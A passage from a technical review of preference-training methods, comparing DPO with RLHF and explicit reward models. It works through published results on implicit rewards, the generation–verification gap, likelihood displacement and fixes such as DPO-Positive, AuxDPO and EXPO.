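| Average reward | | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.42 |

DPO has made the policy worse than it was before training because of the balance of the data, even though none of the labels is misleading. With equal numbers of all three kinds of pair, DPO moves θ in the right direction. If A–B and B–C pairs are equally common, DPO starts to move θ in the wrong direction once A–C pairs make up about 65% of the data.

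An explicit reward model that can score each response separately would learn the scores 1, 2 and 0 from the same pairs, given enough of each kind. A reward model that, like the policy, had only one adjustable number, with the same effect on the three scores, would make the same mistake as DPO. A separate reward model helps here only because it is more flexible than the policy.

The same thing could happen with prose, although a real language model rarely has to sacrifice one training pair for another, because it has billions of adjustable numbers instead of one. Razin and colleagues' models fitted more than 99% of their training pairs. Suppose A is competent but bland, B is original and C is clumsy. If most of the data compares bland writing with clumsy writing, the easiest way for the policy to avoid clumsiness is to become more conventional, which also makes original writing less likely.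 This kind of conflict is more likely to affect the many responses outside the data, or to arise when developers adjust only a small part of the model.

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable correction to the implicit reward of each training response. Without a restriction, the corrections could fit the preferences on their own and leave the policy with nothing to learn. AuxDPO therefore penalises corrections that would change the direction in which RLHF moves the policy. In the example, this requires A and B to have the same correction, while C's can differ. θ alone must then account for the true gap between A and B. B should score 1 higher than A, so when β is 1, θ becomes −0.5 and B's probability rises to 51%. The policy moves in the right direction but stops short of the RLHF optimum, which is at about θ = −1. AuxDPO and RLHF agree when β is large, which is the case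 the proof covers.

The tests used three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. After training on UltraFeedback, Llama 3.1 8B answered 39.3% of the questions in MMLU-Pro correctly with AuxDPO and 27.1% with DPO, up from 25.4% before training. A method can therefore improve on DPO's results without an explicit reward model. But MMLU-Pro consists of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as law and chemistry, so these scores don't show whether AuxDPO preserves finer judgements of quality.

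### When either model is too limited

Shi and colleagues consider what happens when the reward model, the policy or both are too limited, assuming unlimited data and perfect training.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the best policy** | Both methods reach it | DPO does at least as well |
| **Policy can't** | RLHF does at least as well | Either may do better |

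They illustrate the two unequal cases with almost the same example. Two good responses each have a reward of 1, and a bad one has a reward of 0. In the first version, the policy is too limited. It starts from equal probabilities and can only give the bad response a log-probability halfway between those of the two good ones. DPO fits people's indifference between the good responses, which keeps all three equally likely. RLHF with a small β gets rid of the bad response and so gets a higher average reward.

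In this example, RLHF gets a higher average reward than DPO but loses variety. Its policy can make the bad response unlikely only by also making one of the two good responses unlikely, so it ends up writing only the other. DPO keeps both good responses, but it also keeps the bad one. A higher average reward therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a policy reflects people's preferences better, and a developer who wanted variety might not like either result.

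In the second version, the policy is unrestricted, but the explicit reward model can only give the bad response the average of the two good responses' scores. Because the good responses tie, all three get the same score, and RLHF leaves the policy unchanged. DPO finds the best policy, which at β = 1 gives the good responses 42% each and the bad one 16%. Training a policy against an explicit reward model can't recover a distinction that the reward model can't represent, even if the labels contained it.

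Online DPO, which trains on new responses sampled from the policy, doesn't always improve on offline DPO. When the policy is too limited but the reward model is not, online DPO can do as badly as offline DPO, even with a sampling scheme designed to bring it close to the RLHF objective. When the explicit and implicit rewards are equally limited, online DPO can outperform both offline DPO and RLHF, because it fits its reward to the responses the current policy generates.

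Shi and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-2-large, using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. When they froze half of the policy's layers and used the true reward, RLHF did better than online DPO. When they left the policy unfrozen and trained only a small part of the reward model, online DPO did better. Both results agree with the theory, but harmlessness is a coarse quality. Because the researchers imposed the limits deliberately, the experiment also doesn't show which case is typical of current models.

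They expect the policy to be more limited than the reward model in practice, because its task is harder. A policy has to choose each token before the rest of the response exists, whereas a reward model scores the finished response. The policy's probabilities must therefore reflect both the reward and what the reference model is likely to write next.

### How much data each method needs

This difference also affects how much data each method needs. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which each response has two tokens and the unknown part of the reward depends on only k of the first token's d features. With n preference pairs, the average squared error in the predicted reward gaps is at most about k log d / n for an explicit reward model fitted by searching for the best k features, and at least about d / n for DPO. DPO can't take advantage of the reward's dependence on so few features,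 because the probability its policy assigns to each first token also depends on what is likely to follow.

With d = 1,000 features, of which k = 10 matter, k log d is about 69, so DPO would need roughly 14 times as many pairs as an explicit reward model to reach the same error, ignoring the constants in the proof. If this applied to real models, a reward model could learn a subtle preference from far fewer examples than DPO.

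However, searching every combination of features is impractical at scale. For a method that is practical to compute, Shi and colleagues prove only that the error is at most about √(k log d / n). Their lower limit on DPO's error applies once the number of pairs exceeds roughly d², or a million in this example. At that point, the practical method's error is guaranteed to be at most about 0.008 and DPO's to be at least 0.001, so the theorem doesn't show that the practical method is better. The standard reward-model loss also doesn't encourage the model to rely on few features.

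The advantage also depends on preferences being simple. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that a reward model can work well with only 4.2% to 7.5% of its features. With 1,000 features, that would reduce the theoretical advantage to a factor of 2 to 3.5. If judgements of prose draw on many small cues, the advantage could disappear.

Their experiment on real preference data supports the general idea. They trained GPT-2-large on between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs labelled for safety or overall quality. As the data shrank, the explicit reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward. This fits the guess that Razin and colleagues found a larger gap than Lin and colleagues because they trained on far fewer pairs.

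### When training misses the optimum

All of these comparisons except the one about data assume that training finds the best solution to each loss. PPO often fails to find it, as Rafailov and colleagues' film-review experiment showed.

Shi and colleagues nevertheless cite that experiment as evidence that DPO can outperform PPO when the reward model is weak. But PPO also did worse than DPO when it trained on the true reward, so it is risky to infer a reward model's limitations from which method did better.

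### When the reference model favours the worse response

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the equivalence needs a further condition. In every pair, the best RLHF policy must give the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. This holds when

$$\log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r)} > -\frac{r(y_c) - r(y_r)}{\beta}$$

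Some researchers argue that if the reference model favours the worse response too strongly, DPO only improves on the reference model, while RLHF optimises for agreement with people.

A worked case shows that this can't be what separates the methods. Suppose 60% of readers prefer response A to response B, which corresponds to a reward gap of ln 1.5. The reference model is four times as likely to write B, so its odds for A are 1 to 4, or 0.25. With β at 1, the best RLHF policy multiplies those odds by 1.5:

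$$0.25 \times e^{\ln 1.5} = 0.375$$

The best policy still produces B more than twice as often as A, so the case violates Yang and colleagues' condition. If we train with DPO on labels that favour A 60% of the time, the loss is lowest when the implicit reward gap is also ln 1.5, which again gives odds of 0.375. RLHF and DPO therefore give exactly the same policy here, even though the theorem implies that they have different objectives.

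Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the best RLHF policy also gives the worse response a higher probability here, and call this the optimal trade-off between reward and the KL penalty. This behaviour comes from the objective that DPO and RLHF share. Yang and colleagues also address it at that level, by adding constraints to the RLHF objective.

The methods can lead to different policies if the pair has only one label. DPO's implicit gap then keeps growing, and enough training would eventually make A more likely than B. An explicit reward model with a finite gap of ln 1.5 would still lead to odds of 0.375 for A over B. The missing labels cause this difference, which would arise with any reference model.

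Yang and colleagues also warn that DPO's gradient may become too weak to overturn the reference model's preference. DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5 at the start of training, whatever the reference model prefers. By the time the odds in this example are even, the weight has fallen to 0.2 if β is 1. If β is 0.1, which is common in practice, the weight has fallen only to 0.465, so the gradient hardly weakens.

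β also determines whether a mild preference can outweigh the reference model's strong tendency towards another response. The optimal odds of A are 0.375 when β is 1, 0.56 when it is 0.5, and 14 when it is 0.1. The two responses are equally likely when β is about 0.29. If a model keeps using a stock opening that 60% of readers dislike, β may be too large, in which case adding an explicit reward model while keeping the same β would not fix the problem.

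### Matching preferences or maximising reward

Hu and colleagues raise the opposite concern, that DPO can change a policy that was already right. Suppose readers prefer A to B by two to one, and the reference model already writes A twice as often as B. They would leave this policy alone, because its probabilities match readers' preferences. When β is 1, DPO doubles the odds of A to 4 to 1. When β is 0.1, it multiplies the original odds by 2 to the tenth power, which makes them 2,048 to 1.

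Under fairly mild assumptions, DPO, IPO and a wide family of related losses provably cannot improve a policy on prompts where the reference model is poor without also moving it away from the ideal on prompts where the reference model is already right. As β approaches zero, DPO puts all the probability on the single most preferred response, however narrowly people prefer it.

An explicit reward model wouldn't solve this problem, which Hu and colleagues blame on the implicit reward. With accurate rewards, RLHF would also move the odds to 4 to 1 or 2,048 to 1, because it is trained to earn reward, not to match the spread of people's preferences. Whether this is a fault depends on the task. Someone who asks for a fact wants the best answer every time, but someone who asks for several story openings may prefer a range, including one that readers like almost as much as the favourite.

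Their alternative, Explicit Preference Optimization (EXPO), trains the policy's own odds to match people's choices. One version combines two terms:

$$\log\left(1 + \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r)}{\pi_\theta(y_c)}\right) + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big)$$

The first term of EXPO's loss is the DPO loss with β set to 1 and no reference model. The second keeps the policy close to the reference model, and λ sets its strength. When the reference model already matches people's preferences, it minimises both terms, so EXPO leaves it unchanged. In a test with three responses whose ideal probabilities were 60%, 30% and 10%, EXPO came close to all three when the second term was very weak. DPO and IPO put nearly all the probability on the first response.

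Hu and colleagues sampled 25 answers to each prompt from Anthropic's dialogues and measured how varied the wording was. Distinct sequences made up 29% of all two-word sequences for DPO, and 35% and 33% for the two versions of EXPO. On AlpacaEval 2, a squared-loss version of EXPO won 20.3% of comparisons after correction for length and DPO won 16.7%, although their uncorrected rates were almost identical. Varied wording is a crude measure that doesn't establish originality, but EXPO increased it without using an explicit reward model or sampling new responses during training.

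## The argument that judging is easier than writing

An explicit reward model learns from the same preference pairs as DPO, so neither the model nor the fresh responses it labels can add information about readers' preferences. Yet training with a reward model and fresh responses usually works better than DPO. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) argue that this is because judging a response is often easier than writing one, a difference computer scientists call a generation–verification gap.

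One of their examples is a maze. Suppose it has 100 junctions with two ways out of each. To learn a policy directly, DPO needs pairs that show which way to turn at every junction, so it is choosing among 2^100 policies. A reward model only has to learn that good routes reach the exit without crossing a wall. If that is one of about 1,000 simple candidate rules, identifying it takes about 10 bits instead of 100, and each preference label supplies at most one bit. A computer can then work out the turns from the rule without any more data. The saving comes from assuming that the right rule is simple, so the reward model doesn't need to add information.

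### What the argument assumes

The argument depends on four assumptions:

- A simple rule can judge responses that are hard to produce.
- Training needs fewer examples to find a simple rule than a complicated one, even in a network large enough to represent either.
- DPO can't take advantage of the simple rule, because fitting its implicit reward means learning the policy itself.
- A further stage of training can find the policy that the reward model scores best.

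The assumption about training matters because developers usually build reward models at least as large as the policy. Swamy and colleagues prove that RLHF and DPO produce the same policy, however few preference pairs they have, if the reward model and DPO's implicit reward can represent the same functions, the policy is flexible enough and training is exact. They think the methods differ in practice because training tends to produce simple functions, and the best policy for a simple reward can still be complicated.

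The claim about DPO follows from how a policy stores a reward. As Shi and colleagues also noted, the probability of each token has to reflect what could come after it. Let s be the prompt and the response so far, and a the next token. With β at 1 and no reference model, the best policy chooses a with a probability proportional to exp(Q), where

$$Q(s, a) = \log \sum_{y} \exp r(x, y)$$

and the sum covers every complete response that begins with s followed by a. Suppose a response has two words and earns a reward of 3 if they fit together and 0 if they don't. There are ten possible second words, of which five fit the opening word A and only one fits the opening word B. The best policy then begins with A about 3.6 times as often as with B:

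$$\frac{5e^3 + 5}{e^3 + 9} \approx 3.6$$

A reward model only needs to check whether two words fit together. The policy's choice of first word also depends on how many good endings could follow each option, and in a 50-token response, the number of possible continuations is enormous.

Swamy and colleagues also prove that, if the second stage of training loses nothing, RLHF finds the same policy that direct training would find if it searched only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards. The only practical way they know to restrict the search like this is to learn the reward first.

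### The experiments on summaries

The test of this argument used Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, trained to summarise Reddit posts. An explicit reward model and a DPO policy were each trained for one pass over about 93,000 human-labelled pairs, starting from the same fine-tuned model. For the online runs, a policy generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model picked the best and the worst, and DPO trained on these pairs. The policy generated all the summaries before this training began, so this was a single round of iterative DPO.

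Every run used the DPO loss with the same settings, so differences between the DPO and PPO algorithms cannot explain the results. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the model's summary to a human-written one, averaged over three runs.

| Training | 1.4B | 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned starting model | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| DPO on the fixed pairs | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| DPO on the fixed pairs, two passes | 52.2 | not reported |
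| One fresh round from the starting model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| DPO on the fixed pairs, then one fresh round | 59.3 | 59.4 |

A fresh round from the starting model beat ordinary DPO by about 6 points at both sizes, with the same number of training steps. GPT-4o judged 600 posts, so a single run's win rate has a margin of error of about 4 points, and averaging three runs only partly reduces it. But the gain was similar at both sizes, and the result matches those of Tang and colleagues and of Lanchantin and colleagues.

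Like Tang and colleagues' main comparison, this one can't separate the effect of the reward model from that of the fresh responses. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* tests several other explanations for PPO's advantage, including that it comes from training on extra prompts. Nearly tripling the number of prompts in the fresh round raised the win rate by only 0.5 points at the smaller size and 0.4 at the larger. This is evidence against the extra-prompts explanation, at least when the new prompts resemble the old ones.

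Swamy and colleagues also tested whether the reward model benefits from a varied dataset. The original pairs came from many models, so they replaced them with pairs written by the 1.4B starting model and labelled by GPT-4o. Ordinary DPO then won 56.8% of comparisons, and adding a fresh round raised this to 65.2%. They conclude that the advantage doesn't depend on varied data.

The same test also gives some support to a different explanation, that much of the advantage over a single pass of DPO may have come from using the model's own responses, with the reward model contributing less. When the fixed responses came from the model in training, a fresh round from the starting model won 58.8%, only 2 points more than ordinary DPO, compared with a difference of 6.4 points in the main experiment. The comparison with the main experiment is only approximate, because GPT-4o both labelled the data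 and judged the results.

The explicit reward model also predicted human labels on unseen pairs better than DPO's implicit reward, with a likelihood of 0.593 against 0.526 at the smaller size. This measure is unfair to DPO because, with β at 0.05, an implicit reward can order a pair correctly and still give the right answer a probability close to 50%. Picking the best of several summaries is a fairer test, because only the order counts. The explicit model also did better on this test when it had enough summaries to choose from. Picking with the implicit reward could still improve on the DPO policy's average summary, whereas Tang and colleagues found no such improvement when their policies ranked their own responses.

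### When judging is as hard as writing

If the argument is right, the advantage of a fresh round should disappear on tasks where judging is no easier than writing. Swamy and colleagues created two such tasks. In one, they made writing easier by asking for two-word summaries. In the other, they made judging harder by replacing human preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a hidden summary written by a person. A perfect judge would need the hidden summary, and a model that had it could write it out.

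The table compares DPO with DPO followed by a fresh round, both on the 1.4B model. The first three rows are win rates in per cent, and the last is a ROUGE-L score on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | DPO | DPO, then a fresh round | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full summaries, human labels | 49.7 | 59.3 | +9.6 |
| Full summaries, GPT-4o labels | 56.8 | 65.2 | +8.4 |
| Two-word summaries | 21.9 | 23.2 | +1.3 |
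| ROUGE-L as the reward | 0.354 | 0.352 | −0.002 |

The advantage almost vanished in both cases, as predicted. The low win rates on two-word summaries don't explain the small gain there, because even in odds the gain was smaller: a fresh round multiplied the odds of winning by only 1.08, compared with 1.47 on full summaries. With ROUGE-L, a second pass through the fixed pairs raised the score to 0.358, so DPO had not already reached the limit.

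These are the best experiments in favour of the argument, because they confirmed a risky prediction. But other explanations predict much the same results. There are far fewer plausible two-word summaries than full ones, so a fixed dataset covers a larger share of them and fresh responses add less. The policy's 25 attempts were probably also very similar, so ranking them with the reward model would make little difference. And a reward model that can't infer the hidden summary will label new responses badly, so it would help little with ROUGE-L however hard the writing was.

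The two-word result is also relevant to Razin and colleagues' theorem, in which an explicit reward model does better than an implicit one even when responses are a single token long. Swamy and colleagues expect no advantage at that length. However, the theorem concerns words that never appear in training, and few words would be new after tens of thousands of pairs.

Varying the size of the reward model gives more direct evidence that summaries are easy to judge. A 1.4B reward model picked the best of a 6.9B policy's summaries about as well as a 6.9B reward model did. A larger reward model didn't help a 1.4B policy either, whereas a larger policy wrote better summaries.

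The argument also implies that the advantage should disappear with unlimited data, since the pairs would then determine the policy directly. When the researchers trained on different fractions of the dataset, the gap between DPO and a fresh round stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points, wider than the 6 points in the main results. They suggest that even the full dataset is far too small for the gap to close, which may be true but leaves this part of the argument untested.

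### Does DPO need a larger model?

*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, finds that good answers are generally harder to write than to tell apart from bad ones, and that a model needs more capacity to fit the DPO objective well. It attributes part of the difficulty to large vocabularies of mostly rare tokens, which make learning token probabilities inefficient.

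This supports the assumption that DPO has the harder task. Gopalan and colleagues showed what can go wrong when a policy isn't flexible enough. But limited capacity can't fully explain DPO's weaker results, because in Razin and colleagues' experiments, implicit rewards fitted nearly all the training pairs and still ranked unseen chat pairs less accurately than explicit reward models did.

To fix this, the workshop paper removes the softmax, the step that turns a model's scores for possible next tokens into probabilities that add up to one. Without it, raising the score of one word no longer automatically lowers the scores of its synonyms. The paper reports that this makes the implicit reward more effective. However, DPO's derivation relies on real probabilities to connect the reward to the best policy, so the change may make the model better at judging text without making it better at writing.

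### Ranking well without writing well

Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward can rank responses perfectly even if its policy almost never writes a good one. They therefore reject one version of the argument, suggested by some researchers, that the implicit reward ranks responses less accurately because its model has to learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. Swamy and colleagues use a similar idea to explain why the explicit reward model predicted human labels better.

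Their Theorem 1 covers tasks in which every response is either correct or incorrect. Start with the reference model, multiply the probability of every correct response by exp(δ/β), where δ is any positive number, and divide all the probabilities by their new sum, Z:

$$\pi(y) = \begin{cases} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\delta/\beta} / Z & \text{if } y \text{ is correct} \\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) / Z & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

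The implicit reward is then δ − β log Z for every correct response and −β log Z for every incorrect one. It ranks every correct response above every incorrect one, by a margin of exactly δ. Yet the total probability of writing a correct response has grown by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). If β is 0.1, δ is 0.5, and the reference model writes a correct response once in a billion attempts, the new policy is at most 148 times as likely to write one, or about once in 7 million attempts.

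The theorem shows that such a policy exists, so Razin and colleagues also tested whether training produces one. They used Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but nobody knows a fast method that finds one in every network. They trained an explicit reward model and an implicit one from Pythia-1B on pairs of correct and incorrect routes. The explicit model ranked 98.0% of unseen pairs correctly and the implicit one 99.3%, but the implicit model's policy wrote no correct routes, even for networks it had trained on.

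This refutes the claim that a model must write well to rank well. It also counts against the assumption that fitting DPO's implicit reward requires learning to write, at least on this task. If implicit rewards rank prose less accurately than explicit ones, something else must be the cause, perhaps their sensitivity to particular words. But this is only one synthetic task, so DPO could still need more preference pairs than an explicit reward model does on ordinary text.

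The result doesn't show that DPO trains policies to write well. A policy that ranks responses well may still write badly, as Tang and colleagues' offline policies did. Razin and colleagues accept that a generation–verification gap may explain why policies trained with DPO and RLHF differ in quality, and deny only that it explains the difference in ranking accuracy.

Adding an explicit reward model wouldn't necessarily fix the writing either. The policy in Theorem 1 also maximises the RLHF objective with the same β when a flawless reward model scores correct responses δ and incorrect ones 0. In the example above, δ would have to be about 21 times β for half the policy's answers to be correct. Even with a suitable β, a policy that succeeds once in 7 million attempts would almost never produce a correct response for the reward model to score highly.

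### Is taste a simple rule?

Summaries and graph routes are very different from literary prose. The judge assessed the summaries for accuracy, coverage and coherence, and a route is either correct or it isn't. The argument would explain a loss of nuance only if taste were a fairly simple rule that is hard to satisfy.

Some judging is easier than writing. A model can check a sonnet's metre and rhyme far more easily than it can write a good sonnet. Other preferences, such as a dislike of stock openings, are easy both to judge and to satisfy, so for these the argument gives no particular reason to expect DPO to do worse. Readers also often recognise a good line they could not have written, but they draw on years of reading. Their ability doesn't show that a reward model could learn the same judgement from a modest number of preference pairs.

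Originality may be harder to judge than it looks, because it depends on what other people have written. This makes it similar to the ROUGE-L task, where the right score depended on a text outside the response and the reward model gave no advantage. The comparison isn't exact, because a pre-trained model has already learned a good deal about which phrases are common, whereas it had no access to the hidden summaries.

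The test with reward models of different sizes would be worth repeating on stories, with human readers choosing between the results. If small reward models picked stories as well as large ones, and clearly better than chance, that would suggest that taste follows a simple rule. If accuracy kept rising with the size of the reward model, taste would look more complicated. Ivison and colleagues' results hint at the second outcome for open-ended requests, because a larger reward model clearly raised the policy's AlpacaEval 2 score when both reward models had learned from varied data.

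A second experiment could train explicit and implicit rewards on growing numbers of literary pairs and count how many pairs each needs to reach the same ranking accuracy. It would also have to compare the stories that the resulting policies write, because the Hamiltonian cycle experiment shows that a model can match another's ranking accuracy and still fail completely at writing.

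## Training on two responses that are almost alike

Judgements about prose often depend on a few words, as when an editor prefers one of two drafts that differ in a single phrase. A dataset of such judgements would contain many pairs of nearly identical responses. DPO can learn from these pairs, but it can also make the chosen response less likely. In one experiment, models showed less of the preferred behaviour after DPO training than before.

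### What DPO does with the shared words

Suppose the chosen response is "The house was silent all that winter", and the rejected one is the same except that it has "quiet" instead of "silent". The opening words, "The house was", have no effect on the loss because they have the same probability in both responses and cancel when DPO subtracts one implicit reward from the other.

The updates for the words after the difference don't cancel, because those words follow different text. DPO raises the probability of "all" after "The house was silent" and lowers it after "The house was quiet". A language model represents these two contexts almost identically, so each adjustment also affects the other context.

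Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, work out the first step of training on a pair like this, using a simplified model. Let p be the distribution over the next word after "silent", and q the distribution after "quiet". The log-probability of a shared word a in the chosen response then changes in proportion to

$$(1 - p(a))\,(q(a) - p(a)) \;-\; \sum_{v \neq a} p(v)\,(q(v) - p(v))$$

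If the model gives "all" a 90% chance after "silent" and an 80% chance after "quiet", with one other word making up the rest, this comes to −0.02, so "all" becomes slightly less likely in the chosen response. On the same scale, "silent" gains 1 if it and "quiet" started out equally likely. Fifty shared words like "all" would cancel that gain, and more than fifty would make the chosen response as a whole less likely.

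The result depends on the shared words being easier to predict after the chosen word than after the rejected one. If they are harder to predict, the effect reverses and they become more likely in both responses. An original word may well make the next words harder to predict, so the theorem might not apply to pairs where originality decides the preference.

Yuan and colleagues tested the effect of a shared ending by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. When the two responses were single words, "Positive" and "Negative", DPO made the chosen one more likely. When both ended in "sentiment", the chosen response became less likely, and its probability fell further when both ended in "sentiment based on my judgement".

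### How the loss can fall while the chosen response becomes less likely

Suppose both responses in a pair start with a log-probability of −50, and training lowers the chosen one to −55 and the rejected one to −65. With β at 0.1, the implicit rewards are −0.5 and −1.5. The gap between them has grown from 0 to 1 and the loss has dropped from 0.693 to 0.313, even though the policy is about 148 times less likely to write the chosen response than before.

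Yuan and colleagues also derive when this happens. Let $g_c$ be the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability, which is the direction in which to adjust the model to make that response more likely, and let $g_r$ be the same for the rejected response. After one small step of DPO, the changes are proportional to

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_c) \propto \|g_c\|^2 - g_c \cdot g_r, \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_r) \propto g_c \cdot g_r - \|g_r\|^2$$

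Subtracting the second from the first gives the squared length of $g_c - g_r$, which is never negative, so the gap can't shrink. But the chosen response still becomes less likely if the overlap $g_c \cdot g_r$ is larger than $\|g_c\|^2$, and the overlap tends to be large when the responses share many words. If the overlap is larger than $\|g_r\|^2$ but smaller than $\|g_c\|^2$, both responses become more likely. Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected response had the longer gradient, in which case both become less likely. They saw this when they trained Mistral 7B on Reddit summaries. Tang and colleagues had already seen chosen responses become less likely in every kind of run.

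*Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that the logarithm adds to the imbalance. Training can at most double the probability of a next word that is already at 50%, but it can halve the probability of a rejected word any number of times. So lowering the probability of the rejected response is often the easier way to widen the gap.

### Where the probability goes

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the chosen response's probability. It is benign if the lost probability goes to responses that are just as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

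The first experiment was deliberately simple, with a single prompt and two one-word answers. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1%. After five training steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 40 percentage points.

This seems to contradict Yuan and colleagues, who prove that a one-word chosen response becomes more likely. But their proof assumes that training adjusts only the model's final layer, and real training also adjusts the hidden representation that the layer reads. Razin and colleagues show that, apart from an amount that is the same for all words, the log-probability of any other word z rises in proportion to

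$$W_z \cdot (W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{Never}})$$

Here W is a word's list of weights in the final layer. "No" and "Never" have similar weights because they mean similar things. Subtracting one list from the other removes most of what they share, including the fact that both words are negative. The remainder can point in almost any direction, and here it pointed towards "Yes".

However, the reversal was brief. The paper's appendix shows that by the 25th step most of the probability had moved to lower-case "no", a harmless change. With Gemma-2B, the probability of "No" finished well above its starting value, and the fall that Razin and colleagues report happened partway through training. These runs show that displacement can be catastrophic early in training, but they don't show that it remains catastrophic.

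In their second experiment, they tried to make two models that already refused most unsafe requests refuse more. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model marked refusals as better than compliance. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so an existing reward model picked the better one. After one pass of DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts had dropped from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B. The rates on unseen prompts fell by similar amounts.

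In this experiment, the models had written the responses themselves and an explicit reward model had labelled the close pairs, so neither of the usual remedies for offline DPO prevented the failure. Choosing the preferred refusal at random gave similar results, so better labels on those pairs would probably not have helped either. However, Razin and colleagues used the highest learning rate at which training remained stable, 50 times the rate in their other DPO experiments, and a lower rate might have done less harm.

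### Similar in wording or similar to the model?

Razin and colleagues wanted to predict which pairs would cause displacement. Add up the model's hidden representations at every position of the chosen response and call the total c, and do the same for the rejected response to get r. Their centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

$$\text{CHES} = c \cdot r - \|c\|^2$$

This has the same form as Yuan and colleagues' condition for the chosen response's probability to fall, but uses representations instead of gradients. A high score means the rejected response resembles the chosen one and has a larger total. The total grows with length, so pairs with a long rejected response tend to score high even if the texts are not especially alike.

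To test the score, researchers ran DPO separately on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, ranging from the lowest scores to the highest. The probability of the chosen responses rose in the low-scoring groups and fell in the high-scoring ones, with larger falls at higher scores. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement.

The risk comes from similarity in the model's representations rather than from shared words. Two refusals with hardly a phrase in common can have similar representations, while two drafts that differ in one striking word might have very different ones. For two competent poems, the risk therefore depends on whether the model already represents the quality that separates them.

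Razin and colleagues solved the refusal problem by filtering pairs with a length-corrected version of the score. When they kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, which would be about 18 of 370, refusal rates rose. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more. Most of the remaining pairs contrasted a refusal with a compliant answer. This filtering protects the model by discarding subtle comparisons, so it doesn't help a developer who wants to teach the model to write better refusals or better prose.

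### DPO-Positive and later repairs

The best-known repair keeps the close pairs and changes the loss. Pal and colleagues (2024) had noticed, as Yuan and colleagues recount, that chosen responses became less likely when the two responses in each pair were separated by a small edit distance. Their method, DPO-Positive, adds a penalty that applies only when the chosen response falls below its probability under the reference model:

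$$-\log \sigma\Big(\hat{r}(y_c) - \hat{r}(y_r) - \lambda \max\big(0, -\hat{r}(y_c)\big)\Big)$$

The constant λ sets the size of the penalty, and *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024) reports that Pal and colleagues used values from 5 to 500. In the earlier example, the implicit rewards fell to −0.5 and −1.5. With λ at 5, the number inside the logistic function is 1 − 2.5, or −1.5, and the loss is 1.70 instead of 0.313. This is higher than the starting value of 0.693, so the loss no longer favours that outcome. At this λ, the rejected response's implicit reward would have to fall more than six times as far as the chosen one's for the loss to drop below its starting value.

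In Yuan and colleagues' summarisation runs, DPO-Positive and three other methods that reward a high probability for the chosen response all raised that probability. Razin and colleagues tried something similar on the refusal data by adding ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses. This prevented the drop in refusal rates but raised them less than filtering did.

A fall in the probability of the chosen responses is not always a fault, because a model that already writes better than its training data should move away from them as well as from the rejected ones. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, estimate that models weaker than Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote about 80% of the chosen responses in UltraFeedback. When they trained Llama on those responses, the best of the five losses they tried was designed to make both the chosen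 and the rejected response less likely.

Researchers are still proposing fixes for displacement. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces a significant part of it to a few tokens whose probability drops sharply, and adds a loss term that kept chosen responses about as likely as before. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes the measure of distance from the reference model. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) separates out pairs whose two responses differ little according to the model and trains on them with another method.

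The last of these papers also explains why DPO often harms performance in mathematics: only a few responses are correct, so lost probability is likely to move to a wrong one. A request for a story has many acceptable answers, so displacement should do less obvious damage. The policy could still lose the quality that readers preferred while continuing to write competent stories.

### Does an explicit reward model do better?

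An explicit reward model trained on two refusals can make a similar mistake. As the ranking experiments showed, each training pair raises the scores of other responses whose representations align with the difference between the chosen and rejected responses' representations. If what the two refusals share cancels out in that difference, the rest could raise the score of a response that complies.

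It also learns little from such pairs. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, show that the size of the update to a reward model's scoring layer is

$$\big(1 - \sigma(d)\big) \, \|h_c - h_r\|$$

where d is the score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and $h_c$ and $h_r$ are their representations. The first factor is the usual weight for ranking a pair wrongly, but the second has nothing to do with the size of the error. If the reward model is equally wrong about two pairs, and one pair's representations are ten times closer together, that pair produces an update one tenth the size. A dataset with many coarse comparisons can therefore drown out the fine ones. DPO has a related weakness, because its update is proportional to $g_c - g_r$.

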